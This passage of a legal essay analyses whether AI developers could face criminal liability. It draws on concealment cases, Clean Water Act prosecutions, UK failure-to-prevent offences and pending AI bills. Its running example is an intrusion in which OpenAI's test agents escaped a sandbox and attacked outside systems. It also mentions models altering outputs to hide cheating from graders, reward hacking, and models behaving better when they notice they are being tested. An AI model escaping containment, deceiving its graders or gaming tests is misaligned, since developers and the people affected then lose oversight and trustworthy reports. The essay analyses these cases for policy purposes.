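A charge over the injury would have been much harder to bring. The Cruise car did not cause the original accident, as E&E News' *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident* points out. It did cause the dragging, but a prosecutor would have needed evidence that someone at Cruise knew a car might not detect a person beneath it, or consciously disregarded that risk. Ordinary road injuries are also mainly a matter for state criminal law, and this was a federal case. Charging Cruise over its report avoided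 these problems because when Cruise's employees filed it, they already knew what had happened.

### Why concealment is easier to prosecute

In each of the GM, Takata, Boeing, Peanut Corporation, Gree and Cruise cases, the company or its managers admitted, or a jury found, that someone had deceived a regulator or customer or had kept silent despite a duty to speak. The same was true of Volkswagen, which cheated emissions tests. Neither Ford nor Uber, the two companies that prosecutors considered for homicide charges, was convicted.

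Prosecuting a false report avoids several of the problems that a trained system creates. A person wrote or approved the report on a known date, and investigators can compare it with what that person had already read. The prosecutor does not have to treat a machine's act as the company's or prove that the defect caused a particular death. The defendant also cannot argue, as it could against a charge of recklessness, that the product was useful enough to justify the risk, because a product's usefulness does not excuse lying about it.

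The pattern has exceptions. Food law prohibits selling a contaminated product as well as lying about it. Stewart Parnell's convictions included shipping adulterated food, and Blue Bell Creameries pleaded guilty in 2020 to misdemeanours for shipping contaminated ice cream. Concealment charges can also fail. Forkner was acquitted, as were the defendants in the Gree case on the wire-fraud charges. The pattern also reflects which laws exist: because selling a deadly car was not a federal crime, prosecutors had to look for something GM had said or failed to say.

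Prosecutors must still prove knowledge in a concealment case, because people cannot deliberately hide a danger they don't know about. But they need to prove knowledge only of what the company hid, such as a positive test or a run of fires. None of these convictions required anyone to know who the next victim would be.

### From a fixed defect to a measured rate

A developer can know that its model behaves harmfully even if the behaviour is rare, and it must not lie about what it knows. Gree's executives could not have escaped their duty to report by pointing out that most of the dehumidifiers never caught fire.

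It is harder to decide what counts as a defect in an AI model. GM could measure the force needed to turn its ignition switch and compare it with a written specification, and a switch that was too weak on the test bench would also be too weak in a customer's car. A released model's weights are fixed, but its failure rate can change greatly with its instructions and safeguards, as OpenAI's retests of its agents showed. There is also no written specification for the weights, and every model makes some harmful mistakes. If a law required developers to report "defects", they could reasonably ask what failure rate counted as one, and under what conditions.

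This also affects charges over false statements. The claim "Our model does not attack outside systems" could be nearly true of a product with its safeguards on and false of the same model in a test. A prosecutor would have an easier case against a precise claim about the testing. Suppose a developer runs a safety test four times, sees dangerous answers in three, and tells a hospital that the model passed without mentioning those three. That would closely resemble Peanut Corporation's retesting. If the hospital paid for the model because of the claim, the developer could face a fraud charge. It would not matter that the model's answers vary, because the developer would know which results it had left out.

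Boeing's case suggests a related danger for companies that update their models often. A developer might truthfully tell a regulator that a model does not seek outside access, then train it further and find that it now does. Repeating the original statement could then be a crime, as could staying silent if the law required a correction.

The Gree precedent is harder to apply here because it depends on a legal duty to report, and California's frontier AI law imposed no such duty on OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion. The state's civil claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards is closer to the product cases. To prosecute that conduct as fraud, the government would have to identify a false statement, show that the person responsible for it knew about the earlier escapes or another fact that made it false, and prove intent to cheat someone out of money or property.

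None of the concealment cases would help much against a developer who published an accurate failure rate and released the model anyway. A prosecutor would have to persuade a jury, as Indiana tried to do with Ford, that the developer had been reckless about a danger it had not hidden.

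## What environmental prosecutions treated as knowledge

A polluter can be prosecuted even if it reports honestly, so a factory that tells the regulator exactly how much mercury it put into a river can still face criminal charges for doing so. Pollution law is therefore a better guide than most product cases to the legal position of a developer who measures a model's failures accurately and keeps running the model.

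Running a sewage works is also like developing an AI system. The manager of the works knows that some of the plant's discharge will be harmful, and that heavy rain or a blocked filter can make it worse. She does not choose a particular spill, just as a developer does not choose a particular bad answer, but both can measure how much harm the process causes and decide whether to carry on.

### The Clean Water Act's offences

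The Clean Water Act forbids discharging a pollutant from a pipe or similar source into American waters without a permit. A permit usually limits how much of each pollutant its holder may discharge. The U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters* grades offences by the offender's state of mind and extends them to responsible corporate officers.

| Offence | State of mind | Longest prison term, first offence | Fine, first offence |
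|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent violation | Carelessness | 1 year | $2,500 to $25,000 a day |
| Knowing violation | Knowledge, though courts disagree about what the defendant must know | 3 years | $5,000 to $50,000 a day |
| Knowing endangerment | Also knowing that the violation puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 15 years | Up to $250,000, or $1 million for an organisation |
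| False statement, or tampering with monitoring equipment | Knowledge | 2 years | Up to $10,000 |

Edward Hanousek's case shows how little the negligence offence requires. In 1994 he supervised a quarrying project beside a railway in Alaska, where an oil pipeline ran within a few feet of the track. Before he took over, the contractor had covered about 300 feet of the pipeline with railway sleepers, sand and gravel to protect it from heavy machinery. Under Hanousek, nobody covered any more of the pipeline along the 1,000-foot site, except beneath a movable platform for the digger. That October, the driver moved the digger off the platform to clear fallen rocks and broke the pipe. Between 1,000 and 5,000 gallons of heating oil ran into the Skagway River.

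Hanousek was at home when the driver ruptured the pipeline. The judge sentenced him to six months in prison, six months in a halfway house and a $5,000 fine. He argued on appeal that the crime required a gross departure from reasonable care. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Hanousek* (Thompson, 1999) because Congress had written "gross negligence" in another part of the Clean Water Act but only "negligently" in the provision he was convicted under. Hanousek was guilty because of his own failure to protect the pipeline, not because of the driver's mistake.

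If a similar offence covered AI agents that enter other people's computers, a prosecutor could charge OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion without showing that anyone there intended a break-in. The jury would decide whether the company took reasonable care when it restarted its evaluations. It might well acquit, because OpenAI's staff blocked the weaknesses they had found and the agents escaped through a different one, whereas Hanousek left a known danger uncovered for months.

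### What a polluter must know

Michael Weitzenhoff and Thomas Mariani managed a sewage plant in East Honolulu. In 1988, excess sludge began to build up there. They had previously sent the excess to another plant, but now they told two employees to pump it into the ocean near a popular surfing beach. The employees did this about 40 times over 14 months, mostly at night, releasing some 436,000 pounds of solids. When lifeguards complained, the managers told health inspectors that nothing was wrong.

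At trial, Weitzenhoff and Mariani admitted ordering the discharges but said they had thought the permit allowed them. The judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove the men knew they were breaking the law. The jury convicted both men on six counts. Weitzenhoff received 21 months in prison and Mariani received 33.

In *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1993, amended 1994), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions of two sewage plant managers under the Clean Water Act. It held that prosecutors had to prove the managers knew they were discharging pollutants, but not that they knew the discharges violated the plant's permit or the Act. The court relied on an older case about shipping acid, in which the Supreme Court reasoned that anyone who handles obviously dangerous material should expect regulation.

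The dissenters objected that discharging sewage was the plant's lawful job. Every employee knew the plant did this, so that knowledge could not distinguish a criminal from an honest worker. The wrong was exceeding the permit's limit, which for suspended solids was an average of 976 pounds a day. The dissenters calculated that the managers had exceeded it by only about 6% over the 14 months. That figure understates the excess, because the plant's ordinary treated wastewater also counted toward the limit. Their general objection is stronger, since a worker who honestly thought a discharge was within the limit could be guilty of a felony.

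If Attique Ahmad made a mistake, it was about a fact. He owned a petrol station in Conroe, Texas, where water had leaked into an underground tank. A testing company offered to empty the tank and warned him that doing it himself would be dangerous and illegal. A company employee testified that Ahmad replied, "Well, if I don't get caught, what then?" In January 1994 he rented a pump and discharged about 5,220 gallons of liquid from the tank, of which about 4,690 were petrol. Some of it flowed into a creek and some into the city's sewage works, and the fire department had two schools evacuated in case of an explosion.

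Ahmad said he had thought he was pumping out water. A jury convicted him of two knowing violations but could not agree on knowing endangerment. In *United States v. Ahmad* (Smith, 1996), the Fifth Circuit reversed the convictions because the trial judge's instructions had suggested that Ahmad only had to know he was discharging something. The prosecution had to prove that he knew it was petrol. Jurors might easily have disbelieved his account, but they had to be allowed to decide whether it was true.

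Smith distinguished *Weitzenhoff* as a case about a mistake of law. The two courts still disagree about the Act more generally, because the Fifth Circuit refused to treat these felonies as public welfare offences. The Ninth Circuit has since moved somewhat closer to the Fifth. In 2021 it reversed the convictions of a man named Lucero, who had charged construction companies to dump soil and debris near San Francisco Bay, because the trial court had not told the jury that a conviction required him to know the material was going "into water" (Perkins Coie's *Conviction for Violation of Clean Water Act Required Knowing Discharge "Into Water"* (2021)). The disagreement may matter less in practice than in theory. *Water Criminals* (2010) argues that prosecutors are most likely to charge the people in the industry who know the permit system best.

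Suppose Congress made it a crime to knowingly run a chatbot that recommends dangerous doses in more than one of every 10,000 conversations. A manager who knew the rate was three in 10,000 but had never heard of the limit would be in Weitzenhoff's position, and probably guilty. One who believed the chatbot never discussed medicines would have Ahmad's defence. A manager who knew about the errors but thought the rate was half the legal limit would be harder to judge. Under *Ahmad* she would probably be innocent, because she was mistaken about a fact that made her conduct illegal, but under *Weitzenhoff* a prosecutor could argue that knowing about the errors was enough.

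A court would also have to decide whether users of an AI model should expect it to be strictly regulated. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to apply that reasoning to guns, which many Americans own innocently. It also doubted that Congress would want to imprison a car owner who didn't know that his exhaust had begun to exceed the legal limit between inspections. A consumer chatbot is more like the car, while a model that a laboratory runs on hacking tasks with its safety filters off is more like the acid.

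### Violations that were bound to happen

LCP Chemicals used mercury to make bleach and caustic soda in Brunswick, Georgia. It had told the state that its new wastewater system could treat 70 gallons a minute, but the equipment it installed could treat only 35. Its parent company went bankrupt in 1991, and money for repairs ran short. Contaminated water covered the floors where employees worked and sometimes flowed out of the back door.

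In *United States v. Hansen* (2001), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the convictions of three managers. Christian Hansen, who had founded the parent company, went to prison for nine years; his son Randall, its acting chief executive, for 46 months; and Alfred Taylor, who had managed the plant, for six and a half years. Randall had argued that reports he received after a violation could not prove he had known about it on the day it happened. But between August 1993 and February 1994 he received 22 reports listing 110 violations of the plant's water permit, about four a week. The court held that he let employees carry on as before even though he knew that the plant could not comply and that further violations were "inevitable".

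The court treated knowledge of a tendency as knowledge of particular violations. That seems to conflict with the usual reluctance to treat statistical certainty as knowledge, but two features of the case explain it. First, the violations were so frequent that Hansen could be sure of the next one without considering a million uses. Second, the permit had already set the acceptable level of pollution, so a plant that breaks its permit four times a week is exceeding what the law accepts. A railway that expects a fatal accident in the next 20 years, by contrast, may still be running its trains with proper care.

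A developer would be in a similar position if it left its chatbot running unchanged after weekly reports showed the chatbot repeatedly exceeding a legal limit on leaks of customers' data. OpenAI's position before the July intrusion was different because its staff knew of a few escapes and had made repairs since, so another escape was possible but hardly inevitable.

The jury also convicted the three men of knowing endangerment under the federal hazardous waste law, whose wording closely resembles the Clean Water Act's. The charge requires a defendant to know or believe that his conduct is "substantially certain" to put someone at risk of death or serious injury. He must be nearly certain of the danger, but he need not be nearly certain that anyone will be hurt. Safety inspectors had cited the plant over the water on the floors, employees had complained of burns and fumes, and in the spring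 of 1993 the plant had removed 23 workers from the production buildings because of the mercury in their bodies.

An offence of this kind would suit some AI harms better than murder or manslaughter, because it does not require a death. It would still be difficult to apply to a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, because a user facing such a small risk is probably not in "imminent danger". LCP's workers, by contrast, faced mercury and caustic liquid every day.

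Taylor's conviction should worry conscientious managers. He had recommended closing the plant, or at least shutting one of its two production buildings. He resigned as plant manager in July 1993 and returned as an engineer on condition that he would have no managerial duties, but the court found that he had continued to direct how employees handled the waste. His warnings did not excuse him and helped to prove that he understood the danger. If an AI company's head of safety warned against a test and then helped to run it, those warnings could be used as evidence in the same way.

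### Measuring your own pollution

Much of the evidence against LCP came from the company itself. In letters to the state, Taylor reported five excessive discharges in April 1993, 16 in May and 21 in June. The state used the plant's record of violations when it moved to revoke the plant's permit.

The Clean Water Act depends on such reports. The Environmental Protection Agency can require a plant to install monitoring equipment, take samples at specified places and times, keep records and report the results. The discharge figures are public, and a company cannot withhold them as trade secrets. Negligently failing to do the required monitoring is a crime. A plant manager who avoids knowledge by not measuring therefore risks prosecution, while an AI developer can often do this safely.

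The system gives operators a reason to falsify the figures, so the Act also punishes false reports and tampering with monitors. Weitzenhoff and Mariani's sludge entered the pipe beyond the plant's sampler, so the samples were cleaner than the water reaching the beach. An AI company could similarly test a model with its safeguards on and report the results as if they described a version without them.

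When an individual is charged with knowing endangerment, the Act bars courts from attributing to the defendant knowledge that only someone else had. But jurors may consider evidence that he "took affirmative steps to shield himself from relevant information". Congress applied the bar on attributing other people's knowledge only to individuals, which leaves room to argue that a company's knowledge could include what several employees knew.

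### A unit and a limit for models

The East Honolulu permit limited solids in pounds per day, averaged over 30 days, so the plant could not discharge more of them by treating more sewage. A comparable law for AI would need an equally definite unit, which would be difficult to choose. If the law allowed five dangerous answers in every 100,000 conversations, a chatbot with a million conversations a month could give 50 such answers, and one with 100 million could give 5,000. A limit on the total number, like the permit's, would require the company with the busier chatbot to run a safer model.

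Regulators would also have to define a dangerous answer. A laboratory can weigh the solids in a water sample, but even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers about mental health often disagreed. The law would need to specify who grades the answers, what instructions the graders follow and what happens when they disagree.

A company can also exceed a legal limit in testing by chance. Suppose a chatbot's true rate of dangerous answers is exactly five in 100,000 conversations, the most the law allows, and the developer checks 100,000 conversations. On average it will find five dangerous answers, but about 13% of the time it will find eight or more. If the law treated every count above five as a violation, it would often punish companies for bad luck. If it required very strong statistical evidence, companies could benefit from testing as little as possible. A sensible rule would set the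 sample size in advance and specify how far above the limit a result must be to count as a violation.

How offences are counted could also decide whether a fine is trivial or ruinous. Under the Clean Water Act, one operational upset that breaches the limits for several pollutants at once counts as a single violation. A faulty model update might produce 10,000 harmful answers, and the law would need a rule for whether that was one offence or 10,000.

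### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 men on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and causing a huge oil spill. The crew had carried out a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure in a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Memorandum in Support of Proposed Guilty Plea by BP* (2013), BP's two most senior managers on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, supervised the test negligently.

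BP pleaded guilty to 14 counts and agreed to pay $4 billion, then the largest criminal penalty in American history. Eleven counts were for manslaughter under a maritime statute, and another was a Clean Water Act misdemeanour. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty* records BP's admission that the two managers had seen "clear indications" that the well was not secure. Prosecutors might have tried to prove recklessness from this, but these twelve counts required only negligence.

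On the remaining felony charge, BP admitted that a senior executive had misled Congress by supporting an estimate that the well was leaking 5,000 barrels a day while withholding data that contradicted it. The company's own engineers had much higher estimates, and government and independent scientists later put the flow at more than 60,000 barrels a day. For this charge, the prosecution had to rely on what the executive knew about the estimates, rather than on what anyone had known before the explosion.

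The prosecutions of individuals mostly failed. Courts dismissed the maritime manslaughter charges against Kaluza and Vidrine because the statute did not cover men in their jobs, although BP had already pleaded guilty to the same crime on the basis of their conduct. Prosecutors later dropped the other manslaughter charges against them. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour and received ten months' probation, and a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence in 2016. The judge dismissed the charge that David Rainey, the executive accused over the flow estimates, had obstructed Congress, and a jury acquitted him of making false statements. Nobody went to prison over the disaster. As with Boeing's settlement, BP's plea is weak evidence of what the government could have proved at trial.

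BP's record also raises doubts about deterrence. Companies in the group had already been convicted over a deadly refinery explosion in Texas, a pipeline spill in Alaska and a failure to report dumped hazardous waste.

### The Camp Fire

Pacific Gas and Electric's second major criminal case came while it was still on probation for the San Bruno explosion. On 8 November 2018, a worn metal hook broke on one of its transmission towers in northern California and dropped a live power line. The resulting Camp Fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people.

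The company pleaded guilty in June 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. The prosecution was under California's general criminal law rather than a pollution statute, but it raised a similar question about a process with known dangers. The hook was nearly a century old. State investigators found that nobody had climbed the tower to inspect it since at least 2001, and five other towers on the same line had collapsed in a storm in 2012.

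This evidence shows that the company had reason to know its old equipment could fail and had not looked closely enough, which may be enough for manslaughter by criminal negligence. It does not prove that anyone knew the hook was about to break. The fire charge required recklessness, a higher standard than negligence, and the company pleaded guilty to that charge although prosecutors charged no individual. Under the rule in the Massachusetts nursing-home case, a prosecutor at trial would have had to identify at least one reckless employee. Because the company pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether California law required the same.

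The fine was about $3.5 million, close to the legal maximum but a tiny fraction of BP's $4 billion. The civil claims were a far greater threat to a company of that size.

The worn hook is comparable to a known risk in AI training. A developer may know that reinforcement learning often produces reward hacking without knowing whether it has done so in a particular model, just as an electricity company knows that metal wears out without knowing the condition of a particular tower. The electricity company's case was worse because it had an established way to find out. Inspectors know what a worn hook looks like, whereas an AI evaluation can miss a dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

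### Where the comparison fails

A sewage plant's permit lists the pollutants it must measure. A model can develop a behaviour that nobody has listed, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked systems outside their test, which did not measure such attacks. Mandatory monitoring would give a developer knowledge of the harms regulators had anticipated, but might leave it honestly ignorant of others.

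Sampling sewage does not make it cleaner, but some AI models produce text noting that they are being tested, and they may behave better when they treat a situation as a test. A developer could therefore follow every monitoring rule and still report a rate of harmful behaviour well below the one its customers experience. If the developer believed the figure, its report would be wrong but would not be a knowing false statement.

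The people harmed by pollution also usually play no part in releasing it, whereas a chatbot's failure rate depends partly on what users ask. A company could exceed its limit because thousands of people had learned a new way around its safeguards. To make the law fair, lawmakers would have to decide how much of that misuse the developer should anticipate.

The main difference between pollution and computer break-ins is that the law permits some pollution because cities need sewers and factories. It has no comparable reason to let a company's agents break into strangers' computers. The natural limit for break-ins is zero, so regulators would not have to choose a number. But if break-ins were rare, a prosecutor could not use Randall Hansen's case to show that the managers knew the next one was inevitable.

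## Offences that do not depend on intent

A legislature that wanted to punish companies for their AI agents' break-ins could make liability depend on whether the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent them, rather than on what its managers knew beforehand. Britain already does this for bribery, fraud and the facilitation of tax evasion, through failure-to-prevent offences. If someone acting for a company commits one of these crimes, the company is guilty of an offence of its own unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions.

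### Failure to prevent fraud

Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* contains the newest of these offences, which came into force on 1 September 2025, according to Mondaq. The prosecution must prove that:

- the company is large, meaning that it meets at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees;
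- a person associated with the company, such as an employee, an agent, a subsidiary or a contractor providing services on its behalf, committed a fraud offence;
- that person intended to benefit the company, or a client they were serving on its behalf.

A company can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud even if no director or senior manager knew about the fraud and the company gained nothing from it. The Home Office's *Guidance to organisations on the offence of failure to prevent fraud* (2024) gives the example of a salesperson who misleads customers to increase his own commission. He earns it only if the company makes the sale, so a court can infer that he meant to benefit the company too.

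Under section 199, the company has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. It must prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. Jurors who could not decide whether the company had been careful enough would therefore have to convict, whereas in an ordinary criminal case they would have to acquit. The penalty is a fine.

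Juries do not always accept a company's defence that its preventive procedures were adequate. Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, was charged with failing to prevent bribery. A new chief executive had discovered the bribery, stopped a further payment and reported the matter to the authorities. The firm argued that its general policies and financial controls were adequate for a business of its size, but a jury convicted it in 2018. By then the firm had no assets, and the judge imposed no punishment.

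An AI company could already commit the section 199 offence, which does not require proof of the company's own guilty mind. If its head of evaluations falsified a model's safety results to win a contract with a British hospital, the company would have to prove that it had reasonable procedures to stop him. But the offence would not cover a chatbot that had learned in training to mislead customers, because section 199 requires a person to commit fraud, and fraud requires dishonesty.

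### Slabe's offence for AI systems

In the offence Slabe proposed in August 2026, an AI system would take the place of the person who commits fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that the system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system. The prosecution would not have to prove that the system intended anything, or that its conduct matched the elements of an existing crime. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

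Slabe defines deployment to include a company's internal use of a system. This matters for the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI never planned to release the experimental model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the models and was running them itself, so a prosecutor could easily prove that it developed and deployed them.

The harm threshold could be a problem, since Slabe does not suggest a figure. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the monetary harm from the intrusion as limited, and nobody was injured. A threshold of several million dollars might therefore exclude the intrusion, although one that counted the theft of passwords and private code would probably include it.

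Most of the trial would concern OpenAI's precautions. The company could cite its sandbox, its repairs and the previously unknown flaw through which the agents escaped, while the prosecution could cite the disabled safety filters, the restart on 7 July and the light monitoring of research runs.

The verdict under Slabe's offence is hard to predict, but gaps in the evidence would hurt OpenAI rather than the prosecution. In a recklessness case, the prosecution would have to find out who approved the restart and what that person knew. Under Slabe's offence, OpenAI would probably need to call that person to explain why restarting had seemed safe.

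OpenAI might also argue that its containment was no worse than its competitors', since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents that summer. That would be relevant, but a court could decide that the whole industry had been careless.

The proposal has a gap when one company builds a model and another runs it. Suppose a hospital switches off a model's safeguards and the model damages another hospital's records. Under the proposal, the first hospital is not guilty because it did not develop the model. The developer may be able to prove that its safeguards were reasonable until they were switched off. Nobody would then be guilty, even though the first hospital was careless.

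Slabe cites an American precedent for punishing a failure to prevent crime. Banks commit a federal crime if they willfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, and this offence was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. The precedent supports an offence based on poor precautions, but not the reversed burden of proof, because prosecutors must still prove that the bank acted willfully.

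An American legislature could probably shift the burden of proof to the company by making good precautions a defence, so that prosecutors would not have to prove bad precautions as an element of the crime. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state require a murder defendant to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. But the Court said there were constitutional limits to this technique. Slabe's offence might come close to those limits, because the company's precautions would be the only question of fault.

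### Corporate culture in Australia

Australia's federal Criminal Code still requires a mental element but lets prosecutors establish it from evidence about the organisation. Under section 12.3, a company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove this from the conduct of the board or a senior manager. They can also prove it by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that the company failed to create a culture that required compliance. "Culture" includes an attitude, policy, rule or practice in the part of the company where the activity took place.

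A research group that repeatedly fixed the flaws that let its AI agents escape, but never investigated where they had gone, might have a culture that tolerated escapes. The prosecution would still have to prove a criminal act, and section 12.2 attributes an act to a company only if an employee, agent or officer performed it. A prosecutor would have to rely on an employee's decision to start the test, or persuade a court that software can be an "agent". Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions, so few judgments show how a court would apply them.

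Section 12.4 might be more useful. For offences that require negligence, it lets a court look at the company's conduct as a whole, adding together what several employees did even if no individual employee was negligent. In the nursing-home case, the highest court in Massachusetts refused to let prosecutors do this for recklessness.

### Florida's proposal

On 8 September 2026 Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), the law could apply to any business that owns, controls or distributes a system, including one with practical control over the system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Companies could face fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants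 penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) adds that a court might suspend a company's business in the state.

Nobody had drafted the bill when Uthmeier announced it. CBS News reports that legislators will not consider one until their regular session begins in March, unless someone calls a special session.

Uthmeier's office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend, and the law's effect depends largely on that. If prosecutors had to prove that someone at the company meant to help the criminal, the law would add little to Florida's existing rules on complicity. If they had to prove nothing about the company's state of mind, the company could be guilty whenever a murderer got useful information from its chatbot, however good its safeguards were. The law would also have to define taking part in a crime. A break-in by AI agents acting on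 their own might not count, because no person would have committed a crime.

### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, a federal bill to protect children from chatbots, is further along. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The committee sent it to the full Senate on 11 May with substantial changes, which appear in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*.

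| | As introduced, October 2025 | As amended in committee |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Designing, developing or making available a chatbot | Making a chatbot publicly available |
| What the company must know or recklessly disregard about sexual content | The chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting, encouraging or inducing minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct | The chatbot engages minors in such conduct, or erotically describes, simulates or shows it to them |
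| What the company must know or recklessly disregard about violence | The chatbot encourages, promotes or coerces suicide, self-injury or imminent violence | The chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, self-injury, imminent violence or homicide |
| Maximum fine per offence | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Almost every developer knows that its chatbot poses some risk of a sexual conversation with a minor, so the original wording could have made most releases criminal. Under the amended wording, the developer must know or recklessly disregard what the chatbot actually does. That could still include learned behaviour that nobody wrote or wanted. For example, a developer could be guilty if tests showed that its chatbot had sexual conversations with simulated 14-year-olds 2% of the time, it released the chatbot unchanged, and the chatbot then did the same with real children.

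The bill does not specify how often a chatbot must behave in this way, or whether each release or each conversation counts as an offence. If a court treated each conversation as a separate offence, ten could cost a company $2.5 million. The amended bill would not cover the July intrusion, because it concerns only chatbots available to the public.

### Duties to test and to tell the truth

Legislatures can also require companies to test their systems and report the results, as pollution law does for factories, so that skipping a test or filing a false report itself breaks the law.

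Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, a company responsible for self-driving cars commits an offence if it gives the authorities false or misleading safety information, or withholds information that it had to provide. It has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. A more serious offence applies if someone is killed or seriously injured in a connected incident.

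A manager at Uber had told senior colleagues that the company's test cars were hitting things every 15,000 miles. If Uber had been legally required to give that figure to a regulator and had not done so, a prosecutor could have charged the company with withholding it, whatever caused the fatal crash.

The main laws on advanced AI models impose similar duties, but generally without criminal penalties.

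| Law | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (UK) | Give accurate and complete safety information | Criminal, including prison for individuals |
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Civil, up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to California's | Civil, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
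| AI Act (European Union) | Evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Administrative fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The European Commission can fine a developer for negligence, so it does not have to prove intent. But the European duties apply to models that a company places on the market, so they may not cover an experimental model used only inside the company.

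An AI developer that lied in a report could still face charges under ordinary criminal law, as Cruise did over its crash report, but prosecutors would have to prove the state of mind that the offence requires. The British Act makes their task easier by requiring the company to prove that it was careful.

### Why the intrusion may not have been reportable

California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. As Arnold and Llerena explain, three of the four kinds require actual harm, which ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusion caused nothing like this. It could therefore be reportable only if a model had:

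- used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- done so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour;
- shown a materially increased catastrophic risk by doing so.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought deception uncertain because the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI's later report makes deception more plausible because it describes models erasing or altering their outputs to hide cheating from automated graders. A company could still argue that fooling a grader is different from subverting the company's controls. The second condition is easier to meet because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking within a sandbox, not deception or attacks on real companies.

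The last condition is the hardest. Arnold and Llerena consider the intrusion remote from an event that kills dozens of people. Slabe points out that someone could aim the same kind of agent at a hospital network or a power grid. But many improvements in hacking ability could be used against such targets, and if all of them counted, the condition would exclude very little.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that the state laws arguably did not require a report. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, so it could not have required one. Even a compulsory report would have needed little more than the date and a short summary. This leaves a company free to stay silent about an escape that harmed nobody. If a worse escape followed, however, a prosecutor would need a record of the earlier ones to prove the company's knowledge.

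Arnold and Llerena would make companies report escapes and other serious safety failures before anyone is hurt. They also warn that if a reporting duty depends on risk assessments with no minimum standard, a company could avoid the duty by assessing less. California's law has this weakness because it requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to send.

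The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in 2026, would require incident reports, transparency reports and independent audits. Slabe supports better reporting but thinks only a criminal offence can mark the underlying conduct as wrong.

### Punishing careful companies

Some lawyers object to failure-to-prevent offences because a court can convict a company without proof that anyone there was at fault. Slabe replies that the offence he proposes is one of negligence, with the burden of proof on the defendant. A developer that took every reasonable precaution would be innocent, which would protect the careful programmers in Abbott and Sarch's example of the dangerous course materials.

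The reply is persuasive for a company that can prove its care, but it does not help one that was careful and kept poor records. Having to prove care may be fair to a large laboratory, which controls the logs and employs the witnesses, but it is harsher on a start-up with five employees. Section 199 applies only to large organisations, and an AI offence could have a similar limit. However, a size limit would exempt some small developers of dangerous systems, so legislators might prefer a limit based on a model's capabilities.

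Heavy penalties can also make companies too cautious. The Record reports that civil libertarians expect the GUARD Act's fines to make companies keep minors away from even basic AI tools. Nobody knows yet which precautions a court would consider reasonable for a model that finds its own ways around a sandbox. Until that is clearer, Slabe is too optimistic in thinking that the defence to his offence would leave a responsible laboratory with little to worry about. Britain reduced a similar uncertainty by publishing its fraud guidance in November 2024, almost ten months before the offence took effect. An AI offence would need technical guidance, and regulators would have to update it often.

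Another danger is that companies will treat guidance as a checklist and stop thinking. A laboratory could fill in a risk assessment for every test and never cancel a test because of one. The Home Office tries to prevent this by stating that even strict compliance with its guidance is not a guaranteed defence if a company has ignored risks particular to its business. It also says that a company can rarely justify having no risk assessment, and that an out-of-date one may not count. A company that decides not to act on a risk should record the decision and who authorised it.

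Those rules would have been useful on 7 July. A risk assessment written before the agents took over OpenAI's internal service would have been out of date, so the company would have needed a new one before restarting. The rules would not stop a company from producing well-written paperwork, so jurors would have to compare the documents with what the staff did.

### Strict liability in civil law

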